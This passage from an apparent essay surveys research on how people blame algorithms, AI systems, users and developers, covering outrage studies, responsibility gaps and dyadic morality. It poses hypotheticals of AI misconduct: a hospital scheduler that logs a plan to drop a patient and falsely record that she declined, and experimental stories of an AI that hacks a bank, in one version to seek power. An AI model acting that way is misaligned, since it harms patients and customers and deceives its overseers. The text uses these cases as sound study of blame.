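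The first study, with 230 Americans after exclusions, measured how much people thought prejudice had motivated the decisions. On a 100-point scale, they gave the algorithm 54 and the specialist 72, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. They also thought the algorithm had discriminated less (80 compared with 89), although it had treated women the same way the specialist had.

The second study measured moral outrage by asking participants how angry, outraged and disgusted they felt at the discrimination. Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit, a name that could mislead because discrimination by the algorithm still caused considerable outrage.

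They then tested whether perceived prejudice could account for the gap, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the type of agent changes perceived prejudice and how closely perceived prejudice is related to outrage. The estimated effect through prejudice was about 13 points, slightly more than the whole gap of 12, and the type of agent made no detectable difference beyond that. Participants also saw the algorithm's discrimination as less intentional, but when the researchers analysed prejudice and intention together, prejudice accounted for more than twice as much of the gap. However, participants rated prejudice and outrage in the same sitting, so the analysis cannot rule out that outraged people see more prejudice.

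The outrage deficit seems fairly reliable, though often small. In the second study, the researchers found no significant difference among the first 240 people, and found one only after recruiting several hundred more. They also found a deficit in five further studies covering race, age and gender. The differences ranged from 0.26 standard deviations, in a British sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the population, to 0.80. In the British sample, the reduction was clear among men but only marginal among women, the group the discrimination harmed. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

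Stronger evidence on motive comes from a study in which 783 people read about discrimination at Amazon. Their average outrage, on a seven-point scale, was 5.85 when a man called Mr Davie had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. Some read that the algorithm came from a company known for being hostile to women, where men made up 95% of the programmers and earned more. Their outrage was 5.83, almost the same as for Mr Davie. Others read that it came from a company founded by women that treated the sexes equally, and their outrage was 4.96. So people can be as outraged at a machine as at a person if they know of prejudiced people behind it. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge another explanation: participants may have disliked the sexist company, and this may have affected all their answers.

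To avoid that problem, Bigman and colleagues left the programmers out of the next study and varied how human the algorithm sounded. Some of the 737 participants read that it developed tastes and formed opinions like a person, and the rest read that it was a tool for calculation. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of a humanlike machine, and that this cancelled out the effect of motive. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after their prediction had failed.

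The researchers tested 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies and found them less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, by 0.34 standard deviations. Perhaps surprisingly, the gap was larger among workers who said they knew more about AI, and the researchers detected none among those who said they knew least. But the workers were about equally keen for the company to apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, whether an algorithm or a person had discriminated. These responses are closer to demands for accountability than ratings of outrage are. A sample of 155 could easily miss a small difference, but the result gives no sign that less outrage at an algorithm means fewer demands on the company.

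The findings on outrage at the company are also mixed. In a study of 458 people, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at AeonTech for using an algorithm than for using a specialist (24 compared with 11). After they heard about it, their outrage rose to 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist. The rise was smaller with the algorithm, as predicted, but the final levels did not differ significantly. When 211 people judged two companies side by side, they were slightly less negative about the one whose algorithm had discriminated than the one whose specialist had (54 compared with 60). They also gave a company less credit when an algorithm had increased the number of women it hired.

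The effect on legal judgements was larger. In the last study, 225 men in the United States and Canada considered a lawsuit against AeonTech for intentional discrimination. They put the company's liability at 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had done the screening and 67 if a person had, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. But they were told that this type of claim required proof of intentional prejudice, so those who saw less prejudice in the algorithm were arguably just applying the rule. American law also allows claims based on a hiring practice's discriminatory effects without such proof, but the study did not cover them.

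### The opposite finding

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, May 2022) reported the reverse. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as *more* motivated by sexism than a human who had taken the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is not between rival laboratories. The later finding comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no scenarios or effect sizes, so it deserves less weight than the eight studies. Even so, it casts doubt on the claim that people generally see algorithms as free of prejudice.

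One possible explanation is that people judge an algorithm by what they imagine about its origins. The study with the sexist programmers showed how much information about origins can change perceived prejudice. In another small study, Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people how a discriminatory screening algorithm had come about. Participants were about equally inclined to believe that it copied past decisions, reflected its programmers' views or made independent decisions. When beliefs are this unsettled, a slight change in a story's wording might reverse the result. News coverage of biased algorithms may also have made people more suspicious over time, though both explanations are guesses.

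Neither set of results transfers easily to current conversational systems. The algorithm at AeonTech awards stars and never gives a reason, so people must guess its motive from the outcome and what they know about its makers. A chatbot produces pages of first-person text, some of which may describe what it is about to do.

### A system that states its plan

Suppose the staff at Ana's hospital search the scheduling system's log and find an entry from just before it dropped her from the list. According to the entry, removing Ana will probably make her miss her treatment but will bring the average waiting time under the clinic's target, so the system will remove her and record that she declined the appointment.

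If a clerk had written this in a notebook, nobody would doubt that he had acted intentionally. The entry records a belief that harm will follow, which was the most important factor in Cushman's experiments. The harm is described as acceptable for the sake of reaching a target, much as Knobe's chairman described it. The entry also contains a reason, and under the path model a stated reason can be enough to settle whether an act was intentional.

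People may not read a machine's words in the same way. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) conjectures that biased AI outrages people because they treat the systems as "ersatz moral agents", even though no such system reasons, decides or acts in the way moral guilt requires. On this view, a system that writes out a harmful plan should provoke even more outrage.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which told 209 Americans about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. The openly sexist explanation substantially increased blame for the system's developer and also increased blame for the company using it, but had no detectable effect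 on blame for the system itself.

In a second study, with 406 people, an AI system in an emergency room classed Taylor as non-critical when she had symptoms of a heart attack. Here people did blame the system slightly more after the sexist explanation than after a medical one, but the type of explanation accounted for only about 2% of the variation in blame. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima and colleagues found that blame for the machine depended much more on whether a person thought it made sense to blame machines at all.

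These results count against the idea that people automatically treat a machine's stated reasons like a person's. But they do not settle Ana's case, because the system in the experiments gave a one-sentence justification after its decision, whereas the log contains a plan written beforehand that included falsifying the record. Concealment usually strengthens the impression that somebody knew what they were doing. Another limitation is that Lima and colleagues measured blame, and a person could believe that a system intended harm but think it pointless to blame software.

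Such text may not prove intention, because what a language model writes about its reasons may not describe the process that produced its behaviour. A model may also write a sinister plan because a tester told it to play a villain, in which case the plan is no better evidence of intention than an actor's lines. The log entry is more troubling because nobody asked for it and the system then did what it had written.

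The entry would also be evidence about the hospital's managers. If they had seen similar entries during a trial and kept using the system, they would be in much the same position as Knobe's chairman. If they had never looked, Ana could argue that they were negligent because a careful hospital would have looked. She could make either complaint without showing that a scheduling system can intend anything.

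## Who gets blamed when an AI system acts

Suppose Ana complains to the hospital about her missed appointment. The hospital says it bought the scheduling system from a reputable supplier. The supplier says the system kept learning from the hospital's own bookings after the sale, so nobody could have known it would drop her. Both point out that a clerk, Tom, approved that day's changes. Ana could blame the hospital, the supplier, Tom or the software itself.

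Blame can go wrong when an AI system causes harm. There may be nobody who deserves it, people may want to punish somebody anyway, or it may fall on whoever was closest when the system failed.

### Gaps and crumple zones

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility between the maker and the user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode and the user could not have prepared for it.

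Machines that keep learning after they are sold do not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control over the machine's action in such cases to be justly responsible for it, and he calls this problem the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

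Matthias's argument is most convincing about the particular action. The manufacturer could not foresee that the lift would strand this executive, but it could foresee that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, though it may be the main one for Ana. She does not need to show that the supplier foresaw her case to ask why it sold a system that could drop patients unnoticed.

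Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the question of who pays from the question of whom to punish. The law can compensate a victim without finding a culprit, for example through strict liability, a public insurance fund, or vicarious liability, which holds one party liable for another's actions. Retributive punishment is harder to arrange because it aims to give wrongdoers what they deserve, so it requires a person who intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it.

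Danaher expects robots to cause more harm as people use them more, and people to look for someone who deserves punishment for it. Often they will find nobody, because the robots lack the moral capacities that blame requires, and their makers neither intended what the robots learned to do nor recklessly ignored the danger. Even if the makers deserve some blame, each person's share may be small compared with the harm, because they worked in a large team in which nobody controlled the result. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for this mismatch between people's wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it.

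Someone who believes in deserved punishment could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unsatisfied wish to punish is itself dangerous, since people may turn on a scapegoat. He also cites the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their firms. This shows that penalising a company may not satisfy people, although those who wanted bankers punished presumably thought some of them were guilty.

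The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem, in which a person receives too much blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout. When something fails, they may be blamed for a system they only partly controlled.

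Tom could easily be in the same position. Suppose he has to approve 300 changes every morning, with a few seconds for each and no explanation. If the hospital disciplines him, it can tell Ana that somebody has been held responsible for the mistake, and it may never have to explain why it bought the system.

Matthias's claim is about whom it is fair to blame, Danaher's is partly about what people want, and Elish's is about where responsibility ends up in practice. All three could be right about Ana's case. Perhaps nobody controlled the system's decision, Ana wants someone punished, and the hospital blames Tom. Solving one problem may therefore leave the others unsolved. Danaher discusses a proposal to make a company's senior managers responsible in advance for whatever its robots do, as military commanders are for their troops. This might give people someone appropriate to blame, but a rule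 that made the nearest operator responsible instead would only formalize the crumple zone.

### An AI that robs a bank

Experiments can show whom people blame when an AI system acts, though whom they *should* blame is a philosophical question. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system. The system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame the AI heavily without blaming Henry any less.

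Three groups read different versions of the story. Their average ratings were as follows.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Henry told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Henry asked for money quickly, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided to seek money and chose to hack the bank | 73 | 49 |

People put most of the blame on whichever party had chosen the crime. In the last version, the AI was seeking power and inferred that money would increase its influence on society. Yet people blamed it no more than the AI that was only trying to do what Henry had asked. With just over 50 people in each group, a difference of about ten points in either direction is still possible, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that people find a power-seeking AI especially blameworthy.

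In that version, Henry had asked the AI for nothing and had only told it about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, yet people blamed him about as much as when he had asked it for money. Henry may have served as a crumple zone, since he was the only human in the story. The average rating, near 50, could also reflect uncertainty, because individual ratings varied widely and most people did not necessarily choose the middle of the scale.

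Carro and Lagnado report their sample sizes inconsistently. They recruited 159 people for this experiment, but the final groups of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162, and one statistical test implies that the first group had 55. For the next experiment they recruited 160 people and report final groups of 78 and 82, but some tests imply 82 and 86. A few extra participants could hardly produce differences of 24 and 39 points between Henry and the AI, so the main results are probably sound. The errors cast more doubt on findings that only just reach statistical significance.

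In the next experiment, the researchers swapped the roles. Henry's blame averaged 94 when the AI asked for money and he chose to hack the bank, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. The AI's blame averaged 57 when it explicitly ordered the hacking, compared with 87 for Henry when he had given that order. So people blame machines, but they blame a person more for doing the same thing, which fits the algorithmic outrage deficit.

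The experiment most relevant to AI companies added the system's developer as a possible target of blame. In one version, Henry asked for money, the AI chose to hack the bank, and the developer had not done adequate security tests. Blame averaged 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for Henry. In the other version, Henry ordered the hacking. The developer had learned from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Blame averaged 88 for Henry, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI.

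The developer received a great deal of blame in both stories, even though it was further from the crime than the AI. People blamed it about as much for skipping tests as for ignoring test results. This might mean that companies can't avoid blame by not looking for dangers, but the stories also differed in what Henry did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping tests.

In the story where the AI chose the crime, blame for Henry fell from 50 to 36 when the developer was added, while blame for the AI did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado suggest that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The evidence for this is thin because the fall in Henry's blame was barely significant, it comes from comparing two separate experiments, and the researchers found no significant difference between the change for Henry and the change for the AI.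 In the new story, Henry also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which one would expect to increase his blame.

The way a story describes the software may also affect who gets blamed. In a final experiment, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, his blame averaged 28, compared with 70 for the language model and 79 for the tool. If this holds outside the laboratory, readers may blame the user more when a news report mentions only a user and "the AI" than when it explains how the system works and who built it.

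Carro and Lagnado found that people still held humans responsible when the AI chose the crime, and they say this runs counter to the responsibility gap. But Matthias argued that in certain cases nobody could *justly* be held responsible, and people may blame someone unjustly. His gap also concerns makers who have done nothing wrong, whereas the developer in these stories had skipped or ignored its tests. The results do suggest that people will rarely fail to find a human to blame, provided someone tells them what the developer did.

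### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

Blaming the machine has practical consequences when somebody has to pay for the harm, because software has no money and a court cannot find it at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the machine's share of the fault. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each read two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a dangerous diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

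The experiment had three phases. First, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned some of the legal rules that turn fault into payments. They could then revise their answers while a calculator showed the financial consequences.

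Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of them. When each story is counted separately, participants did so in 97 of 389 cases. People who thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so blaming a machine may not depend on seeing it as a person. Participants blamed the AI more often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data (40% and 37%), where the company had helped cause the harm, than for the fake kidnapping and the diet plan (16% and 10%), where the company had not.

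Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user instead of the company. To determine whether blame has leaked, they calculate where it should have gone in two ways. In the first phase, three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically. The table shows that division and how each of them divided the blame once they could no longer assign any to the AI.

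| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take the AI's whole share, so leakage is the AI's original share minus the increase in the company's share. The participant who raised the company's share from 40% to 55% had no leakage. The one who raised it to 47% had 8 points of leakage, of which 2 went to the victim and 6 to the user.

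The proportional measure assumes that when the AI is removed, everyone else's share grows in proportion. The three remaining shares totaled 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. The participant who gave exactly those figures leaked nothing by this measure. The participant who gave the company 30% leaked 17 points (47 minus 30), or 25 points by the absolute measure. After learning that the company's AI system could not bear any fault, this participant assigned the company less fault than before.

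Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 cases (73%) by the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional one, which cannot be calculated for two cases where the AI had received all the fault. Neither figure includes small changes. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shifted blame, because the higher one includes people who only kept the other shares in proportion. But the absolute measure may be the right one if a company should answer for its AI system as it answers for an employee. Using the proportional measure is more like treating the AI as a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts usually divide among the others in proportion to their fault.

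Victims can lose money either way. Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and the court deducts the author's own share of the fault. The author could recover $90,000 if the company took the AI's share, but only $75,000 under the answer that assigned the author 25% of the fault. If each defendant must pay only its own share and the user has no money, the author would collect $55,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second.

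Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. This rule would let the author collect the full $75,000 from the company, but not what the author lost by being assigned a larger share of the fault. By the absolute measure, blame shifted to the victim alone in 23 cases. The European Union has gone further by making producers strictly liable for AI products released from 9 December 2026.

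Every participant was told that an AI system cannot bear fault, and no comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing this. Some of the leakage may therefore reflect second thoughts rather than the instruction. Real juries also deliberate, and their verdict forms do not list the AI. If jurors silently pass the AI's share of the fault to the victim, the verdict will not show it.

### The wish to punish a machine

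Ana may want more than compensation. In 2005, Small and Loewenstein extended their work on identified victims to identified wrongdoers. They found that people punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, even when they learned nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' reported anger appeared to explain the difference.

This might help explain why people sometimes blame the wrong party. Tom is an identified wrongdoer, and so, in a sense, is a chatbot with a name. The supplier may have reached its decision to sell the scheduling system over dozens of meetings, and no single person stands out as having made it. If people punish more readily when they have a particular target, they may try to punish Tom or the software first. But this extrapolates from a study of human wrongdoers, and it needs testing on machines and companies.

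Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, looked for research on whether people want to punish AI and found very little. In earlier experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But most would not grant the systems the property or independence that a punishment might take away. They also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could at best correct the system's behaviour.

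People may act differently in the moment. Ungless and colleagues describe a study by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's share, then later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. An unfair split in a game is much less serious than a death or a ruined business, so the study shows only that people sometimes punish a machine they know cannot suffer.

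Danaher considers whether people's habit of blaming machines could close the retribution gap. In the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If people treated robots this way, they might satisfy their wish to punish without needing a guilty human. Danaher objects that they would only be deceiving themselves, and he worries that companies could exploit this. In one experiment he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more autonomously and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A company could therefore make people more likely to blame its product by making it seem independent and not having it explain its actions.

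Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does after an AI system causes harm and what victims and the public want. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to feel satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. If she is right, Ana might remain angry at the scheduling system even after the supplier paid a large fine. But she might come to see the supplier as the real cause once she learned what it had known.

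### Does blame stop at the machine?

Blaming a machine could keep people from demanding accountability from its makers, either because doing so satisfies them or because the makers then seem less at fault. It could also lead to such demands, because someone who is angry at a machine may go on to ask who built it.

There is some evidence that blaming an AI system can replace blaming the people behind it. One of Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. Companies may encourage this. Ungless and colleagues report that Air Canada tried to distance itself from inaccurate information given by its chatbot, but a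 ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

The way researchers ask about blame affects how much blame they find shifting from others to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to divide 100% of the fault, so any share they gave the AI left less for everyone else. Carro and Lagnado's participants used separate scales and blamed both the AI and its developer heavily. A jury that divides fault in percentages has to trade one party's share against another's, but the public can be furious with both a chatbot and the company that released it.

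Other participants shifted the blame from the machine to its maker. One mock juror assigned the AI's share of the fault to the company, explaining that if a machine cannot be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". In Bigman and colleagues' study, Norwegian technology workers were less outraged at an algorithm than at a person, but demanded about as much of the company in both cases. But people do not always shift blame this way. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study based on publicised AI failures in which people saw more wrongdoing by the AI when its failure violated a moral norm, but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

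People may object to an AI system because no one could be punished for the harm it causes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the objection that if a military robot caused harm, no programmer, commander or machine would be morally responsible. People who accept this objection may demand that armies not use such robots at all.

The least studied possibility is that punishing the machine satisfies people. No participants in these experiments were told that a company had deleted or withdrawn its AI system and then asked what the company still owed. People could see withdrawal as punishment of the machine, as a repair, or as an admission that the company should never have released it, and what they demanded next would probably depend on which they saw.

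Evidence is also missing for the cases closest to loss of control. Carro and Lagnado added the developer when Henry had ordered the hacking or asked for money, but not when the AI pursued its own goal. Nguyen and colleagues studied accidents in which there was always a user whom people could blame. Neither experiment shows what people would think if a system acted against the wishes of everyone involved. They might put all the human blame on the developer, or see it as another victim of its own system. Both sets of stories also involved familiar losses, such as stolen money and deleted files, which people would easily recognise as harm whoever had caused them.

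## How closely a harm resembles a typical wrong

According to the theory of dyadic morality, people make moral judgements by comparing an event with a rough mental picture of a typical wrong, rather than by checking it against a definition of wrongdoing. The better the event fits that picture, the more they condemn it.

### The template

The theory's defenders illustrate it with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." The verb is invented, so readers cannot know what the man did, yet they tend to decide immediately that it was immoral. They know only that he acted deliberately, that he did it to a little girl and that she cried.

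According to the current version of the theory, people condemn an act when it violates a norm, makes them feel bad and seems harmful. Giving a stranger a million dollars violates a norm, but nobody feels bad about it. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it violates a norm and disgusts the other diners, but most would call him revolting rather than immoral because he has not harmed anyone.

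In this theory, "harm" requires an intentional agent who damages a vulnerable patient, and this pair is the "dyad" in the theory's name. A landslide that kills a family does not count. Feinberg would have called it a harm without a wrong, so the theory's "harm" is closer to what he meant by a wrong. For an act to count as harm, people only have to perceive the agent, the patient and the link between them, so someone who believes that pornography damages the soul perceives harm in it, but someone who doubts that souls exist may not.

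Some acts are better examples of immorality than others, just as people find a robin a better example of a bird than an ostrich. Hardly anyone condemns a one-year-old who squashes an ant, while almost everyone would condemn a chief executive who hit a two-year-old in the face. When researchers asked 100 people to write down the first morally wrong act that came to mind, more than 90% named something like murder, theft or abuse, with a clear agent and a clear victim. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, compared this template of agent and victim to a series of drawings in which Picasso reduced a bull to about a dozen lines. The last drawing is recognizable as a bull even though it does not look much like any particular one.

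### Testing the comparison

Invented verbs are useful for testing the theory because nobody has learned a rule against what they describe. In *Promiscuous condemnation*, Hester, Payne and Gray randomly combined 76 invented verbs with common first names. In their first experiment, 54 Americans read sentences such as "John pelled" and "John pelled Mary", and had five seconds to classify each as immoral or not immoral. Participants chose "immoral" for 23.7% of the sentences in which someone acted alone and 52.2% of those in which someone acted on another person.

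In another experiment, with 64 people, some of the sentences also described how the target of the act reacted. Participants called 67.9% of the acts immoral when the target cried, screamed or showed other distress, 38.7% when the sentence did not mention a reaction, and 17.3% when the target laughed or smiled.

These differences are large, but the task was odd. Participants had to choose between two labels that both brought up immorality, and a reader who sees "who cried" may reasonably wonder why the writer mentioned it. Hester and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking other participants to rate John's character, without mentioning morality. These participants also thought worse of him when he had pelled somebody. An agent and a patient made condemnation about twice as common, but people still split almost evenly over "John pelled Mary".

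### Supplying what is missing

The theory also proposes that when people see part of a typical wrong, they tend to fill in the rest, which the theory's defenders call dyadic completion. An overview in The Psychologist describes a template that people use both to detect harm and to fill it in where it seems to be absent. After an accident or a natural disaster, people may look for an official, a company or a god to hold responsible. People who think flag burning is wrong tend to believe that it hurts somebody.

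One experiment by Hester and colleagues tested whether people assume intent when none is stated. Its 81 participants read that John had pelled Mary intentionally, that he had done so accidentally, or just that he had done it. Participants called the last version immoral only 12.2 percentage points less often than the intentional version and 48.4 points more often than the accidental one. If they had treated it as neutral, it should have fallen about halfway between the two. A repeat of the experiment gave gaps of 8.0 and 52.5 points.

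The evidence was weaker when people rated John's character, because the ambiguous version then fell almost exactly in the middle. Reading habits could also explain the main result. English sentences of this form usually describe deliberate acts, so a reader of "John kicked Mary" assumes that John meant to kick her. Participants may have assumed that "pelled" was deliberate too, and only then judged the act.

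People often see victims in wrongs that are supposed to have none. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues asked adults in Philadelphia and Brazil about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, a case that psychologists have often treated as harmless. Of those asked, 64% thought the pair deserved punishment, and 59% named someone they believed it had harmed. In a later study of supposedly harmless wrongs, people saw more harm when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. This is hard to explain if people reason their way to a victim afterwards to defend a judgement they have already made.

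If both effects are real, they can reinforce each other. When an act seems slightly harmful, people think it slightly wrong, which leads them to notice more harm in it and then to think it more wrong. Smoking is a plausible example. It was mostly a matter of taste until people began to worry about children breathing secondhand smoke, and then many came to see it as a moral issue. The loop could also help explain why opponents and supporters of genetically modified food disagree about the facts as well as the ethics.

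### Who makes a convincing victim

A wrong needs a victim, and people find some victims more convincing than others. Gray and Wegner, in *Moral Typecasting*, showed 69 people pictures of Sam, who pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and Roger, whose leg is cut by a flying shard. Each was either 5 or 25 years old. People held Sam less responsible and thought he had acted less intentionally if he was 5. They also thought Roger felt more pain if he was 5.

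Gray and Wegner go further, arguing that people typecast one another as either agents or patients, so that seeing someone in one role makes it harder to see them in the other. For example, it is hard to think of Gandhi as fragile or to hold Dickens's Tiny Tim responsible for much. Across seven studies, people saw those who did good or evil as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them. They were also more willing to inflict pain on people who did good than on people who did nothing.

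Children should therefore be the most convincing victims of an AI system. A child's vulnerability should also make the chatbot or its maker look more like an agent. By contrast, according to Gray and colleagues, people see corporations as having a great deal of agency and little capacity to suffer, so they should find them easy to blame and hard to pity. If a company's own AI system deceives it, the company might present itself as the system's victim, and people who accepted this would presumably blame it less. But this defence may not work, because a company is such an unconvincing victim, and nobody seems to have tested it.

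"Humanity" is hard to picture as a victim. It includes infants, but also the people who build AI systems, sell them and decide where to use them, so it is both the agent and the victim in the dyad. It also has no face or body that anyone could imagine in pain. Typecasting implies that a warning about danger to children would be more persuasive than one about danger to humanity, even though humanity includes all children.

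People also disagree about who is vulnerable. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability", which are beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. The researchers sort possible victims into the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. These assumptions predicted people's moral judgements and charitable behaviour. Changing the assumptions experimentally also changed people's moral evaluations, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation.

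A danger to everybody does not fit neatly into any of the four clusters. Liberals may be more likely to respond if they see it as something technology billionaires are doing to workers or the poor. Conservatives may more readily accept that everyone is exposed, but want to know which individuals will suffer. These are guesses from the general pattern, but if they are right, campaigners could not persuade everyone with one description of the victims.

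### Critics of the theory

Some critics argue that people blame others without perceiving both halves of the dyad. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2012) pointed to cases in which people condemn an act that clearly hurt nobody or blame someone who seems to lack agency. In related work on character, people thought it was worse to beat a woman than a cat, but thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person. If people judged only by harm, they would probably think worse of the man who beat the woman.

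Defenders of the theory reply that people judge character by how much harm someone seems capable of. Participants also thought the man who beat the cat was more likely to enjoy the suffering of others and less likely to help the homeless. The defenders explain negligence similarly, arguing that people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because they can easily imagine the crash. This seems right about drunk drivers, and it would explain why people might condemn an AI company for a reckless release that injured nobody. However, people can imagine some harm from almost any act, and the more the theory relies on imagined harm, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against it.

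Supporters of moral foundations theory argue that people can condemn an impure or disloyal act without perceiving any harm. They hold that liberals build their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on these and on loyalty, authority and purity. Supporters of the dyadic theory reply that people's judgements of harm and purity are nearly inseparable, with correlations above .87 in some studies. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, written by some of these supporters, adds that one of their own studies found significant differences between liberals and conservatives in only 12% of its analyses.

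Opponents writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology accused Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch", in which they test the modest claim that harm, very broadly defined, is central to morality, and then announce that they have proved the bold claim that all moral judgement comes from a single template. The complaint has some force, because a definition of harm that includes damage to souls and social order covers nearly everything people condemn. Both camps agree that an intentional agent hurting somebody is the most typical and most universal kind of wrong, but they disagree about how people judge acts that have no victim. If moral foundations theory is right, people might condemn a loss of human authority over machines as a violation in itself, without having to imagine anyone suffering from it.

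Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow (2022) challenged the theory by finding harms that hardly anyone calls wrong. In one example, a boxer hits his opponent to win a match. In another, Jen breaks up with her boyfriend Greg to have more time for her coursework, although she knows he will be depressed. Jen acts deliberately and Greg suffers, yet most people do not think she has done anything immoral. Royzman and Borislow concluded that moral judgement depends too much on context to be reduced to a template.

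Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, replied that these cases lack injustice. They first gave the original stories to 301 Americans. In 591 of 602 answers, participants agreed that the main character had put his or her own interests first, but most saw no injustice. Those who did see injustice usually also called the act wrong. The correlation between the two judgments ranged from .42 for Jen's story to .85 for the boxer's.

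The researchers then rewrote four of the stories for another 888 people. In one, Mark declines to renew two employees' contracts and invests in new software instead. Some participants read that the two were his least experienced workers and that the change would finally make the company profitable. Others read that they had worked exceptionally hard and helped make the company a success, and that Mark would gain only slightly more profit. In each of the four stories, the less just version led more people to call the act wrong. The effect was very large in the boxing story, where the less just version had the boxer win with an illegal punch, and much smaller in Mark's.

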